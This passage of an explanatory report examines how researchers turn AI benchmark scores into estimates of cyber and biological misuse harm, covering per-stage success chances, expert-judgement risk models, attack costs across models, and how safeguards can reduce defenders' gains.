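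Researchers can also easily misidentify the binding stage. For one type of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues borrowed their estimates from a model of ransomware attacks, in which AI helped most with getting into a network and running malicious software there. In tests on the cyber range The Last Ones, however, the main obstacles were moving through the network and taking data out. When the researchers varied the chances of success at those two stages within plausible limits, the overall chance ranged from about 5% to 12%. They don't use this figure in their estimate of total harm, but it shows how sensitive such a calculation can be to the chances assumed at each stage.

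For biology, Anterola and colleagues propose applying a common threshold only when experts find that AI substantially helps with the physical stages that hold an attack back, so another high score on planning questions would not trigger it. They can't yet apply the proposal because nobody has published the necessary estimates for each stage.

Better estimates would still be hard to check. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record to compare the estimates with. In cybersecurity, researchers can at least correct some of their estimates using data on breaches and security flaws. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured several biological stages directly, but only for novices in a laboratory that was already equipped.

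### How much rests on expert guesses

The most detailed attempt to turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm comes from cybersecurity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. They criticise the usual practice of adding safeguards when an AI model reaches a capability threshold. They argue that this approach never measures risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

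Each of the nine models combines four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first estimated these quantities for attacks without AI, using past incidents, threat reports and expert review. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of cyber skills. A computer simulation combines the answers into a range of possible harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the same approach in general terms.

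AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine models. The number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage all contributed, and none was consistently the main cause. A safety score that measures only the chance of success would therefore miss much of the estimated increase.

These results rest heavily on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for just one of the nine models, then discussed their disagreements and revised their estimates. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. On the attack that both groups assessed, the simulated estimates of harm from AI were lower than the human ones and less uncertain.

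The human experts' estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for chances of success. They also differed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They hope that publishing the numbers will let other experts see precisely where they disagree, which isn't possible with a label such as "high risk".

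The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that means. Since the 1970s, engineers have estimated the risk of nuclear accidents by following chains of failures. This method is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model because people can use it in ways that nobody has listed, whereas a reactor has known parts. Jackson and colleagues also discuss networks of linked probabilities, which can represent how one stage depends on another and which researchers can update as new test results or incidents come in. But these networks need even more estimates from experts, who often struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

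### Attempts, severity and defence

Even a perfect estimate of the risk per attempt would leave out three things that determine total harm:

net harm = attempts × average chance of success × harm per success − harm that defenders prevent using AI

In the first example, the average chance of success stayed at 1.2%. If the new model also attracted 50% more attackers, and each successful attack did 20% more damage, total harm would rise by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8), but the safeguards would still appear to offset the gain in capability.

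Cheaper models could increase the number of attempts. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek's model was less capable on The Last Ones, but that may matter little to someone who attacks many poorly protected targets and needs only a few successes. Attacks can also become more severe if AI lets an attacker choose larger and better-defended victims.

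Anterola and colleagues show how important these terms could be. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, plausibly between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Using their own assumptions about attackers, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They intend this as a target for auditors to test, and don't claim that any existing safeguards meet it.

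The $67.9 billion estimate leaves out what defenders gain from AI. About $50 billion of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented three quarters, to $30.7 billion. Even if it prevented all harm from common crimes, more sophisticated attacks would add about $18 billion. These figures all depend on the same assumptions, so they are better for showing which terms matter than for forecasting losses.

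Safeguards can also make a model less useful to defenders. Suppose a stricter filter prevents attacks that would have cost $2 million but stops security teams from finding flaws that later cost $3 million. Fewer attackers get through and the developer's safety score improves, but total harm rises by $1 million.
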